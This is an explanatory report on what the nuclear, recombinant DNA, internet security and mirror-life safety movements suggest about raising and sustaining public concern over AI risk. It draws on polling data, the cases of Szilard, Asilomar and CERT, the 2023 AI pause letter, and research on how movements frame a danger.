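# What nuclear, biotechnology and internet safety movements teach about raising and sustaining concern over AI

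## The three histories and why people in AI study them

Nuclear, biotechnology and internet safety movements are organised efforts to reduce the dangers of a new technology, mostly begun by people who worked in the field. Physicists were worrying about an atomic bomb by 1939, six years before one existed. Molecular biologists began to question some of their own experiments in 1971. Computer security specialists organised after 1988, when a self-copying program clogged thousands of machines on the early internet. In the past few years, people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale have studied these episodes. Some want a model for an institution, while others want to know how a small group of experts gets the rest of the world to worry about a danger, and what happens to that concern afterwards.

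A safety community is the set of researchers, advocates, officials and funders who work together to reduce the dangers of one technology. Membership depends on that work rather than on profession, so a foundation officer who has never seen a reactor may belong, but a physicist who designs warheads and never thinks about arms control does not. Members work in different ways. *We've Been Here Before*, by the historians of science Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer went from a leading post in the wartime bomb programme to advising the US government. Younger colleagues founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists and lobbied lawmakers from outside.

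### Gravity, urgency, concern and salience

Arguments about whether the public "cares" about a danger often confuse four things. Gravity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Urgency is the belief that people must act on the danger now. A danger can be grave without being urgent, as with the sun eventually making the Earth uninhabitable. Concern is the share of people who say a danger worries them when a pollster asks about it. Salience is how high people rank an issue among all others when nobody prompts them.

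People tend to see nuclear weapons as a grave problem but not an urgent one. Harrington (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that most citizens, in countries with and without the bomb, arguably view the weapons negatively. Only a small minority joins any effort to raise awareness of the danger or to abolish the weapons. One explanation Harrington offers is that people think the most dangerous years ended with the Cold War.

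For AI, the widest gap is between concern and salience. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same month, Gallup ran its long-running *Most Important Problem* survey, in which people name the country's biggest problem in their own words. Just 1% gave an answer that Gallup files under "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI, while 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living. The technology figure had not risen above 1% since March.

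Part of that gap comes from the questions. People asked about human survival only have to agree that it is worrying, whereas people asked Gallup's question have to think of AI before everything else. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that salience is relative because voters have limited time and attention. The Gallup question is also an imperfect gauge of importance. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared it with a version that asks for the most important "issue" and got strikingly similar answers. Even the reworded question mostly tracked how far people saw something as a problem at the time. A low score for AI may therefore mean that people do not see it as a problem yet, even if they think it matters a good deal.

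Still, the gap remains when one survey asks the same people both questions. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Some 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI in their top two. On these rounded figures, only about 2% of voters did both, so most of those who prioritize AI seem to have some other reason.

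Urgency about AI is harder to judge from polls. In the Quinnipiac survey, 30% wanted US companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, reported the same preference for slowing over stopping. Respondents give up nothing by answering this way, and a person can favour a slower pace for many years without feeling that the matter is urgent.

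Public concern can also rise suddenly and then level off. The share of US adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center (2026). It reached 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 52% again in June 2026, although the capabilities of AI systems had changed enormously in those three years. The sociologist David Meyer, writing about campaigns against nuclear weapons, warns that the salience of an issue "bears no necessary relationship to its urgency or importance".

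### A timeline

"Internet safety" refers to two movements that have little in common besides the internet. The computer security movement grew out of engineering and protects machines and data against intruders. Its typical institution is the response team, a group of experts whom the owner of an attacked system can call. The movement to protect children online grew out of parents' groups, charities and legislatures, and works mostly through law. Its members worry about what children see, who contacts them and, more recently, how companies design the services that children use. The two movements sometimes conflict. Many security specialists defend end-to-end encryption, which keeps everyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message, while some child protection groups object that it hides abuse.

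Within biotechnology, this report focuses mainly on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1974 a group of biologists asked for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on some experiments with it. Aidinoff and Kaiser give most of the dates below for the bomb's early years and for recombinant DNA. The later nuclear agreements and the 2018 case are described in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND.

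| Date | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Nuclear | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find the first sign of nuclear fission, in Berlin. |
| 1939 | Nuclear | Leo Szilard urges physicists to withhold results on fission; Albert Einstein signs a letter of warning to President Roosevelt. |
| August 1945 | Nuclear | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
| August 1946 | Nuclear | The US Atomic Energy Act hands control of nuclear work to a civilian commission. |
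| 1957 | Nuclear | Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). |
| 1963 | Nuclear | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agree to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. |
| 1968 | Nuclear | States begin to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. |
| 1971 | Biotechnology | The cancer researcher Robert Pollack objects to Paul Berg's plan to put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria. |
| July 1974 | Biotechnology | Berg and colleagues publish a letter asking for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. |
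| February 1975 | Biotechnology | About 140 people meet at Asilomar, California, and agree on safety rules for the work. |
| June 1976 | Biotechnology | The US government issues research guidelines; the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, holds its own hearing. |
| November 1988 | Internet (security) | The Morris worm spreads across the internet; the US Defense Department funds the first emergency response team. |
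| February 1996 | Internet (children) | The United States enacts the Communications Decency Act, most of whose limits on indecent material the Supreme Court strikes down in 1997. |
| October 1998 | Internet (children) | The United States enacts a law to protect the personal data of children under 13. |
| November 2018 | Biotechnology | A Chinese scientist announces the first babies born from edited embryos. |
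| October 2023 | Internet (children) | Britain's Online Safety Act becomes law. |

### The technologies side by side

The comparison below covers each technology when its safety community was forming. For biotechnology, that was the 1970s, before there was much of an industry.

| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | The internet | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | States | University biologists, then companies | Researchers on public money, then private firms | Mainly companies |
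| How many builders | One state in 1945; ten in all since then, by Vermeer's count | Many small laboratories | Too many to count: anyone can write software or run a site | A few firms at the front; many more can adapt openly released models |
| Disaster before the warnings? | No in 1939; yes for everyone who joined after Hiroshima | No | Security: some warnings came first, but the 1988 worm prompted the organised response. Children: no single disaster | No catastrophe of the kind the warnings describe |
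| How visible the harm is | Very: ruined cities, filmed tests | Hardly: the fear was of a microbe escaping | Mixed: a network failure is obvious, harm to a child often private | Everyday harms are visible; the catastrophic ones remain forecasts |
| How much is secret | Almost everything | Little | Little in the technical standards; much inside companies | Much research is public; the leading models are company secrets |
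| Who profits | States gain power; contractors earn fees | Few at first, biotechnology firms later | Service providers and platforms, and firms that sell security | AI companies, their investors and suppliers |

Sources disagree about the row on builders. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once a developer releases their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Vermeer, however, says AI and nuclear technology both have an extremely high threshold of technology and expertise. Vermeer's point holds for training a leading model, which takes a great deal of money and hardware, while the paper's holds for copying a finished one, which takes very little of either. Nuclear weapons can't be copied this way, because a state that steals a bomb design still needs the uranium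 or plutonium.

People also argue over whether a disaster came first. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, grants that AI has no equivalent of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to demonstrate the threat. Vermeer adds that the bombings, pictures of later tests, and accidents such as Chernobyl gave the public a lasting fear of nuclear technology that AI may never match. But Röhrlich finds it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved believed they could not prevent the spread, and the IAEA was not founded until more than a decade later.

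Secrecy and profit were linked in the nuclear case as they were not in the other two. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of information secret by default and gave the state a monopoly over fissile materials, which in practice kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress amended the law in 1954. Recombinant DNA research needed only bench-top equipment in ordinary city laboratories, Aidinoff and Kaiser note, so the neighbours had a stake in it.

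### Who in AI uses these histories

Company heads, campaigners and academics use the three histories for different ends. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, cited the IAEA to the US Senate as a precedent for regulating AI. Hundreds of AI and policy experts signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked controlling AI with preventing nuclear war in importance but proposed no institution to do it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause on the largest AI experiments, which Vermeer likens to the earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering. In October 2023 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published a joint statement arguing for openness and broad access, the values that shaped the early internet. In the academic literature, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on the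 nuclear comparison alone.

Vermeer's report, which RAND published on 19 August 2024, is a good example of how researchers study such histories. It covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from how governments and engineers had governed them when governing AI, and also because they differ so much from one another. For each, he tells the history, compares the technology with AI, and examines whether the people involved agreed on norms, whether there was something physical to control, and how government and private bodies worked together.

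Vermeer then scores the four technologies on whether they posed security or safety risks, had both civilian and military uses, had high barriers to entry, and involved physical assets that someone could control. Nuclear technology meets all of these criteria. Encryption meets only the first two, and Vermeer treats it as the cautionary case. From the late 1970s the US government used export controls to try to limit the spread of strong encryption. Determined users obtained it anyway, American software firms lost sales, and products deliberately weakened for export left security holes that specialists were still finding in 2023.

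Vermeer uses the scores to answer the question "what is AI like?" conditionally. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can track, something like the nuclear system may suit it. If AI poses little risk, it could be governed much as the internet is, with private bodies setting standards by consensus. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he looks to genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies turned researchers' own norms into guidelines. Different kinds of AI may fall under different cases, and he expects none of the old models to fit completely.

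Vermeer asks how to govern a technology, and this shapes what he leaves out. He scores the internet as posing no security or safety risk, because its designers saw no overt danger to human safety or national security at the start. His history of the internet therefore covers how engineers and funders agreed on standards, and says almost nothing about the response teams that followed the 1988 worm or the campaigns to protect children. He discusses the people who raise an alarm mainly in his chapter on genetic engineering, where he observes that, as with AI, the researchers and developers themselves are often the ones pointing out the risks.

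## Starting a safety community: who speaks first and what they ask for

Whoever first notices a danger in a new technology has to decide whom to tell and what to ask of them. Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists not to publish their results. Paul Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to stop some experiments, including a kind that Berg had planned. After the 1988 internet worm, computer specialists wanted a contact they could call in an emergency. In December 2024, biologists warned about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells, and asked that nobody make it.

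### Szilard and the fission papers

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped the Nazis and settled in England, worked on the problem alone for more than five years. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) traces his idea of a chain reaction to 1933, when he realised that if a neutron striking a nucleus released two more neutrons, those could strike other nuclei and the process would sustain itself. He knew of no element that behaved this way, but he patented the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. He expected many people to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists did find it premature. They thought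 his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and some suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent.

The discovery of fission gave Leo Szilard a candidate element for a chain reaction, uranium. By January 1939 he was in New York, where he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

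Physicists next needed to find out whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris was well placed to do so, and on 2 February Szilard wrote to him. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and to publish nothing if they found neutrons. But he wrote tentatively, telling Joliot that the letter was only to explain a cable that might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot on other business and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

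Szilard's group at Columbia had found the same thing. Fermi disliked holding the papers back but accepted the majority's decision, and the *Physical Review* delayed them. On 31 March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Paris with a better scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted the plan could work but went along with it, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers.

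Joliot refused because his team believed in open science, needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that copies passing between four countries would stay out of German hands. Weart adds that the French knew of only two backers, both Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. They had also read a mistaken news report suggesting that the secret was already out in America. On 22 April, *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

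A second attempt a year later did much better. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but a senior colleague at Columbia sided with Szilard and the figure stayed secret. The US government declined to help, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Research Council committee, asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it, and they agreed. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official history of the bomb project, calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful. By then the German army was overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who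 ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the arrangement six months earlier.

The carbon figure may have been the most valuable thing the physicists kept secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work in a reactor, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace is more cautious in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much, because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons.

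Aidinoff and Kaiser report that the silence also confirmed the suspicions of Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists, who noticed how few papers on fission the *Physical Review* was printing and pressed their government harder. One of them, Georgy Flerov, wrote to Stalin in April 1942. People without inside knowledge could also spot the gap, since TIME magazine reported during the war that American journals had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

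It is uncertain how much harm this did. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. In a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, The New York Review of Books noted that Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a secret British report that a bomb was feasible. That report probably mattered more than the missing articles. Still, the episode shows a weakness in trying to keep a whole subject secret, because people who know the field can see when its best researchers stop publishing.

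### Berg, Asilomar and the first guidelines

The biologists' story begins with a dispute over one experiment. In the summer of 1971, Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, lectured at a summer school in Sicily on his plan to join DNA from a monkey tumour virus to other DNA. About eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025). The same year, the cancer researcher Robert Pollack heard about the plan from Berg's graduate student, Janet Mertz, and objected to putting the virus's DNA into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg was annoyed and somewhat disbelieving, but he asked colleagues what they thought and then put the experiment on hold, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015).

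Berg's decision to give up his experiment resolved little once other people could do the same work. In June 1973, at a conference on nucleic acids, Herbert Boyer described a method that made it far easier to join DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there voted to write to the president of the National Academy of Sciences and ask for a group to study the risks, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made the letter public. In response, the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. By then, as TIME's *DOOMSDAY* recounts, other laboratories were asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry foreign genes into bacteria. Some wanted them for the type of experiment Berg had given up, and he recalled being "really shocked."

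His committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and its letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA, and they called for an international meeting to decide what to do next. They kept the list of deferred experiments short partly because they thought a longer one would put people off. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was the first in the history of science and everyone observed it.

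The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The organisers invited mostly molecular biologists, many of whom wanted to do the experiments in question. They also invited a few speakers on law and ethics and, by the count in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* (2023), twelve journalists. They may have included the journalists because they feared accusations of a cover-up so soon after Watergate. Critics complained that the organisers had left out experts in public health and the environment.

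The organisers deliberately left human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. Newspapers and magazines had been debating the first for years, and one working group still called for a treaty against military uses. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objects that the meeting also ignored what companies might do with the technique. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, have said that the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. That is probably true if success means agreement among the participants, but it doesn't answer Krimsky's objection, which concerned matters on which they had no special expertise.

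On the last evening of the meeting, a law professor frightened many participants by explaining what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research injured someone. The organisers had planned to submit their recommendations without a vote because they expected no consensus. When participants insisted on voting, a large majority approved them. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind, voted against them, as did Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. According to one account, some scientists were too intimidated to vote as they wished.

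The recommendations matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. Containment could mean protective equipment and sealed rooms, or strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based largely on this scheme, and laboratories had to follow them to receive NIH funding. Companies complied voluntarily. The city of Cambridge held its own hearings before allowing the work. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety built up.

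Grace notes a bias among the scientists that affects who is likely to speak first. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to consider their own experiments safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Pollack has said he would probably have explained away his worry if it had threatened his own research. He knew enough to see the problem in Berg's plan and had no stake in the result.

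### The worm and the response team

The computer security movement formed after an accident. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread between computers by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing weak passwords. Its copies kept infecting machines that already had one, until many became too slow to use. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet, was a rough guess at the time. Specialists had known about some of the weaknesses it exploited for years, and Morris's father had co-written a paper on easily guessed passwords in 1979.

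Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities took the worm apart and wrote fixes within a couple of days. Distributing the fixes was harder because many sites had disconnected from the network that normally carried such messages, so people telephoned whoever they knew. A friend of Morris's had anonymously posted instructions early on for stopping the worm, but they reached almost nobody in time.

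The specialists who met the following week to review the episode therefore had a specific gap to fill. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency was funding a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, later called the CERT Coordination Center. The team ran a 24-hour telephone hotline, collected reports of security flaws, passed them to the companies that made the software and told users how to protect themselves, but it had no authority to order anyone to act. Other organisations set up their own teams. A second worm showed how poorly the teams coordinated, and in 1990 a group of them founded an international forum.

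CERT was easier to set up than Szilard's scheme or Berg's moratorium because it didn't require people to agree about a hypothetical danger or researchers to give anything up. It was also designed for accidents that people could survive and learn from, like the Morris worm that led to its creation.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the danger of mirror bacteria, supported by a technical report of about 300 pages. Cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the mirror images of these molecules. The enzymes and immune cells that deal with bacteria mostly recognise them by shape, so a mirror bacterium might be able to infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of an immune response. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not attack it. The signatories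 included two Nobel laureates and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell and had given up the project.

They thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Berg's committee had asked for a pause while someone designed better precautions, but this group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. They wanted research on individual mirror-image molecules to continue, since some could make long-lasting drugs.

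Scientists then discussed the warning at Asilomar in February 2025, at a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and at further meetings in Paris in June and Manchester in September. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of another part of the Asilomar programme, observes that the 1975 meeting encouraged people to equate physical containment with safety. That assumption fails for organisms intended for release, and it is not much use for mirror bacteria either if a single escape could be irreversible.

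Most of the argument since has been about which research to restrict. Cells use ribosomes to make proteins. A mirror-image ribosome would help produce mirror molecules, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping the molecular work. Almost everyone can agree not to make a mirror cell, because nobody is close to making one, but a limit on ribosomes would require particular laboratories to give up work now.

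Warnings this early are rare, and Grace was looking for them when she wrote her two case studies. Sceptics had told MIRI that AI safety combined several features seldom found in successful efforts, such as a novel danger, little support from eminent scientists, little chance to learn from mistakes, and action at least fifteen years before the harm. Grace found that Asilomar shared some of these features but had plenty of eminent support and dealt overwhelmingly with experiments that were already possible. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) treats Szilard's secret patent as a reasonably good example of early action, since he filed it eleven years before the first bomb and may have expected a longer wait. But according to MIRI, the patent didn't keep the idea secret or interest the military. Mirror life may be a better test of early action, but the result is years away.

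### Secrecy, a pause, rules or a response team

Secrecy makes sense when the danger lies in what a particular opponent could learn. It is hard to maintain, because every laboratory able to make the discovery has to cooperate and one refusal can undo the effort, as Joliot's did. Young researchers also lose publications their careers depend on. Szilard suggested a fund to compensate them, but nothing came of it. A safety community that hides its evidence can also hardly recruit supporters or expose its reasoning to criticism.

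A moratorium leaves people free to argue in public. AI Impacts compared five cases in which scientists wondered whether their research might cause a catastrophe. Some scientists called for a moratorium in each of the three cases where people could not agree on the size of the risk: recombinant DNA, sending messages to extraterrestrials, and AI. Physicists did not ask for one when they wondered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because they could calculate the answer. A pause therefore suits a danger that people don't yet understand, provided that they use the time to learn about it. Berg's moratorium on recombinant DNA research ended with a conference. It was also fairly easy to keep, because a biologist who broke it would have gained little without publishing the result, which would have revealed the violation.

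Rules can last much longer, but somebody has to enforce them. The NIH could do so easily because it funded most of the research. A response team needs the least cooperation, but it is the wrong thing to ask for when there might be no recovering from the first failure. One request can also lead to another, as Berg's pause led to rules. Breit's voluntary censorship gave way to a system of state secrecy that the physicists did not control. In 1946 the army was already inviting physicists to publish some of the work withheld during the war, according to APS News (2024), but that year's Atomic Energy Act made secrecy the default for nuclear weapons.

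### Five conditions for self-governance

Whether colleagues comply depends on the circumstances as well as the wording of the request. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2021) examines six attempts by scientists or companies to limit a technology's dangers with little help from government: Szilard's campaign, Asilomar, attempts by biology journals to restrict dangerous papers, and efforts by synthetic biologists, makers of synthetic DNA and nanotechnology companies. Five conditions seemed to help. The first is that the risk is "salient", by which Loke means that events have made it seem plausible, not that voters rank it highly. The others are that governments look ready to regulate if nobody else acts, that the field is small, that gatekeepers such as journals or large customers support the effort, and that scientists with strong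 reputations do too.

Loke acknowledges that he spent an hour or two on each of about twenty candidates before choosing the six, and that half or more of them come from biology. A more serious limit is that all six are cases in which somebody tried, so they can't show what makes people try. At most, they suggest why some attempts went further than others.

Comparing the two attempts in Szilard's campaign gives a slightly better test, because the people and the subject stayed almost the same. The table applies Loke's conditions to those attempts and to three later requests. It omits CERT, which the government paid for from the start.

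| | Fission, spring 1939 | Fission, mid-1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mirror life, 2024–25 | AI pause letter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk seems plausible | Disputed: Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all doubted a bomb was near | More so, with Europe at war | Yes: the experiments were ready to go | Yes to many specialists, though still distant | Disputed among AI researchers |
| Threat of regulation | No | No | Yes | Slight | Some, but slow |
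| Small field | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few leading firms, huge field |
| Gatekeepers' support | Partial | Yes: journals and the National Research Council | Yes: journals, the Academy, then the NIH | Some | No one able to stop a company |
| Credentialed support | Divided | Yes, some of it reluctant | Strong, with prominent dissenters | Strong | Strong but divided |
| Result | Failed | Worked within the United States | Universal compliance | Undecided | No pause |

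Between 1939 and 1940, the field stayed small and the government became no more inclined to step in. The differences were the war and the arrival of a gatekeeper. Breit did not have to persuade every physicist in the country, because a few editors could hold up any paper sent to them. The threat of regulation mattered at Asilomar, where many scientists hoped to keep outsiders from writing the rules, but the physicists restricted publication without that threat, as Loke points out. A small field seems to help but not to be enough. Eminent scientists do not seem to need to be unanimous, since many opposed the Asilomar recommendations.

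If gatekeepers matter this much, AI is in a difficult position. Loke recommended working through journals and conferences, which made some sense in 2021, but a company can train a model and profit from it without publishing any research. Loke also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought that even biologists would now find a voluntary consensus far harder to reach, because their community is larger and commercial pressure is stronger.

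### How AI borrowed the Asilomar model

The Future of Life Institute explicitly followed the example of the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In January 2017 it held an invitation-only conference at the same site, where researchers and entrepreneurs, along with some economists, lawyers and philosophers, agreed on 23 voluntary principles for AI. On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter that cited those principles. The signatories, who included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months while experts worked out safety protocols. No pause followed, and by the end of the year Google had announced what it called its largest and most capable model.

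Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the institute copied the worst part of the 1975 Asilomar conference by letting the people who develop a technology define its problems and then present the answers to everyone else. They accuse the institute of using this model to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading priority, and to strengthen industry's hold on the rules. Their strongest evidence is a workshop held at Asilomar in 2000, where many of the original organisers met with philosophers, historians and lawyers. The group concluded that the 1975 format no longer suited the times, because opinion had polarised and scientists now had commercial interests that undermined their claim to govern themselves. The institute adopted the format seventeen years later, in an industry with far more money at stake.

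Defenders of the 1975 Asilomar conference can argue that a narrow meeting is sometimes the only kind that reaches a decision. Berg and Baltimore say roughly this, and Berg thinks the presence of journalists kept the meeting from looking like a secret deal. The 2017 AI conference modeled on it drew people from a wider range of professions. The 2023 letter seems unlikely to have been an attempt to tighten the industry's control, because its signatories wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions and called on governments to impose a moratorium on the industry's main work if companies would not pause it quickly.

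The criticism is therefore fair when applied to the 2017 principles but much weaker against the letter, although the public could only sign a text whose questions others had chosen. Wider participation would probably not have made the pause succeed. Berg's committee named two types of experiment, included people who would have to give them up, and pointed to a meeting where the matter would be discussed again. The 2023 letter covered every system above a certain level of power, and most of its prominent signatories did not run the companies that would have to stop. Elon Musk, who signed, had registered his own AI company that same month. Berg has since argued, as Grace reports, that publicly funded scientists should ally themselves with the public before commercial interests become involved, but in AI those interests were involved well before 2023.

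## Describing the danger: fear, urgency and something to do

A safety community that appeals to people outside its profession has to describe the danger to an audience that cannot check the science. Every such message has a frame, which defines the problem, who is responsible and what should be done. The message also has to give people a reason to take part. In the 1980s the sociologist Robert Benford spent four years observing the American campaign for nuclear disarmament to learn what reasons activists gave recruits and one another for taking part. He published the results in 1993 as *You Could Be the Hundredth Monkey*.

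### Four vocabularies of motive

Benford sorted the activists' reasons into four "vocabularies of motive". Severity is how terrible a nuclear war would be. Urgency is the need to act now. Efficacy is the belief that an action open to the audience would reduce the danger. Propriety is the duty of a decent person to take part, whatever the odds of success. His title comes from a story popular in the movement, in which monkeys on a Japanese island learn one by one to wash sweet potatoes until the hundredth monkey learns and all the others suddenly know how. The story was zoologically wrong, but it worked well as an efficacy message because it implied to each recruit that one more person might make the difference.

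These vocabularies can undercut one another. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reports that when disarmament activists stressed the severity and urgency of the threat, they lost some of their own belief that they could do anything about it. If a war could start any week and end civilisation, collecting signatures outside a supermarket seems futile, and a short deadline rules out slow remedies such as elections and treaties. The activists got round the problem by talking more about duty, which doesn't depend on the chance of success. Appeals to duty probably work better for keeping members than for recruiting them, since strangers have not yet accepted the obligation.

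People who agree on how severe a danger is may also disagree about who or what is to blame. Peace groups in the 1980s fought bitterly over whether the main cause was moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the United States or the Soviet Union. The cause a group blames tends to limit the remedies it can propose. For example, a better telephone line between Washington and Moscow will not satisfy someone who blames the defence industry.

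It is uncertain how much any of this affects the size of a movement. In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, Benford (1997) admitted that he and his colleagues had not shown that frames affect mobilisation at all. They usually started from a successful campaign, looked at what its activists had said and assumed a connection. He wanted studies of messages that failed. The atomic scientists had provided such a case fifty years earlier.

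### The radio campaign of 1946–47

After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted an international body to control atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. "One World or None" was their message and the title of a 1946 collection of essays, about half of them by Nobel laureates, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive*. Fear was part of the plan. Oppenheimer wrote in January 1946 that it would not help to "rub the edges off this new terror". *A Long March* (Weigel, 1987) quotes the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who hoped the bomb might increase the fear of war enough to make a real world organisation possible.

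The public disagreed with the scientists about the remedy. In a poll of October 1945, 17% of Americans wanted the new United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs, and 85% approved of Truman's decision to use them. In February 1946 William Higinbotham, chairman of the new Federation of American Scientists, asked the War Advertising Council, which ran public service campaigns, for help in changing minds. *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* (Melillo, 2023) reports that from late summer, announcers and hosts read the scientists' warnings on some of the country's most popular radio programmes, including Bob Hope's. Listeners heard in one November spot that ignorance about the atom was "a keg of dynamite" and that they were sitting on it.

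Melillo blames the campaign's failure on frightening people without giving them anything to do as individuals. The scientists disagreed about what to ask for, and could not raise the money for a pamphlet to go with the broadcasts. One spot in September did tell people to read the newspapers and form discussion groups, and reminded them that their vote might someday matter. But listeners who did this still had no proposal to support, no bill to write to Congress about, and no reason to think that either step would bring international control closer.

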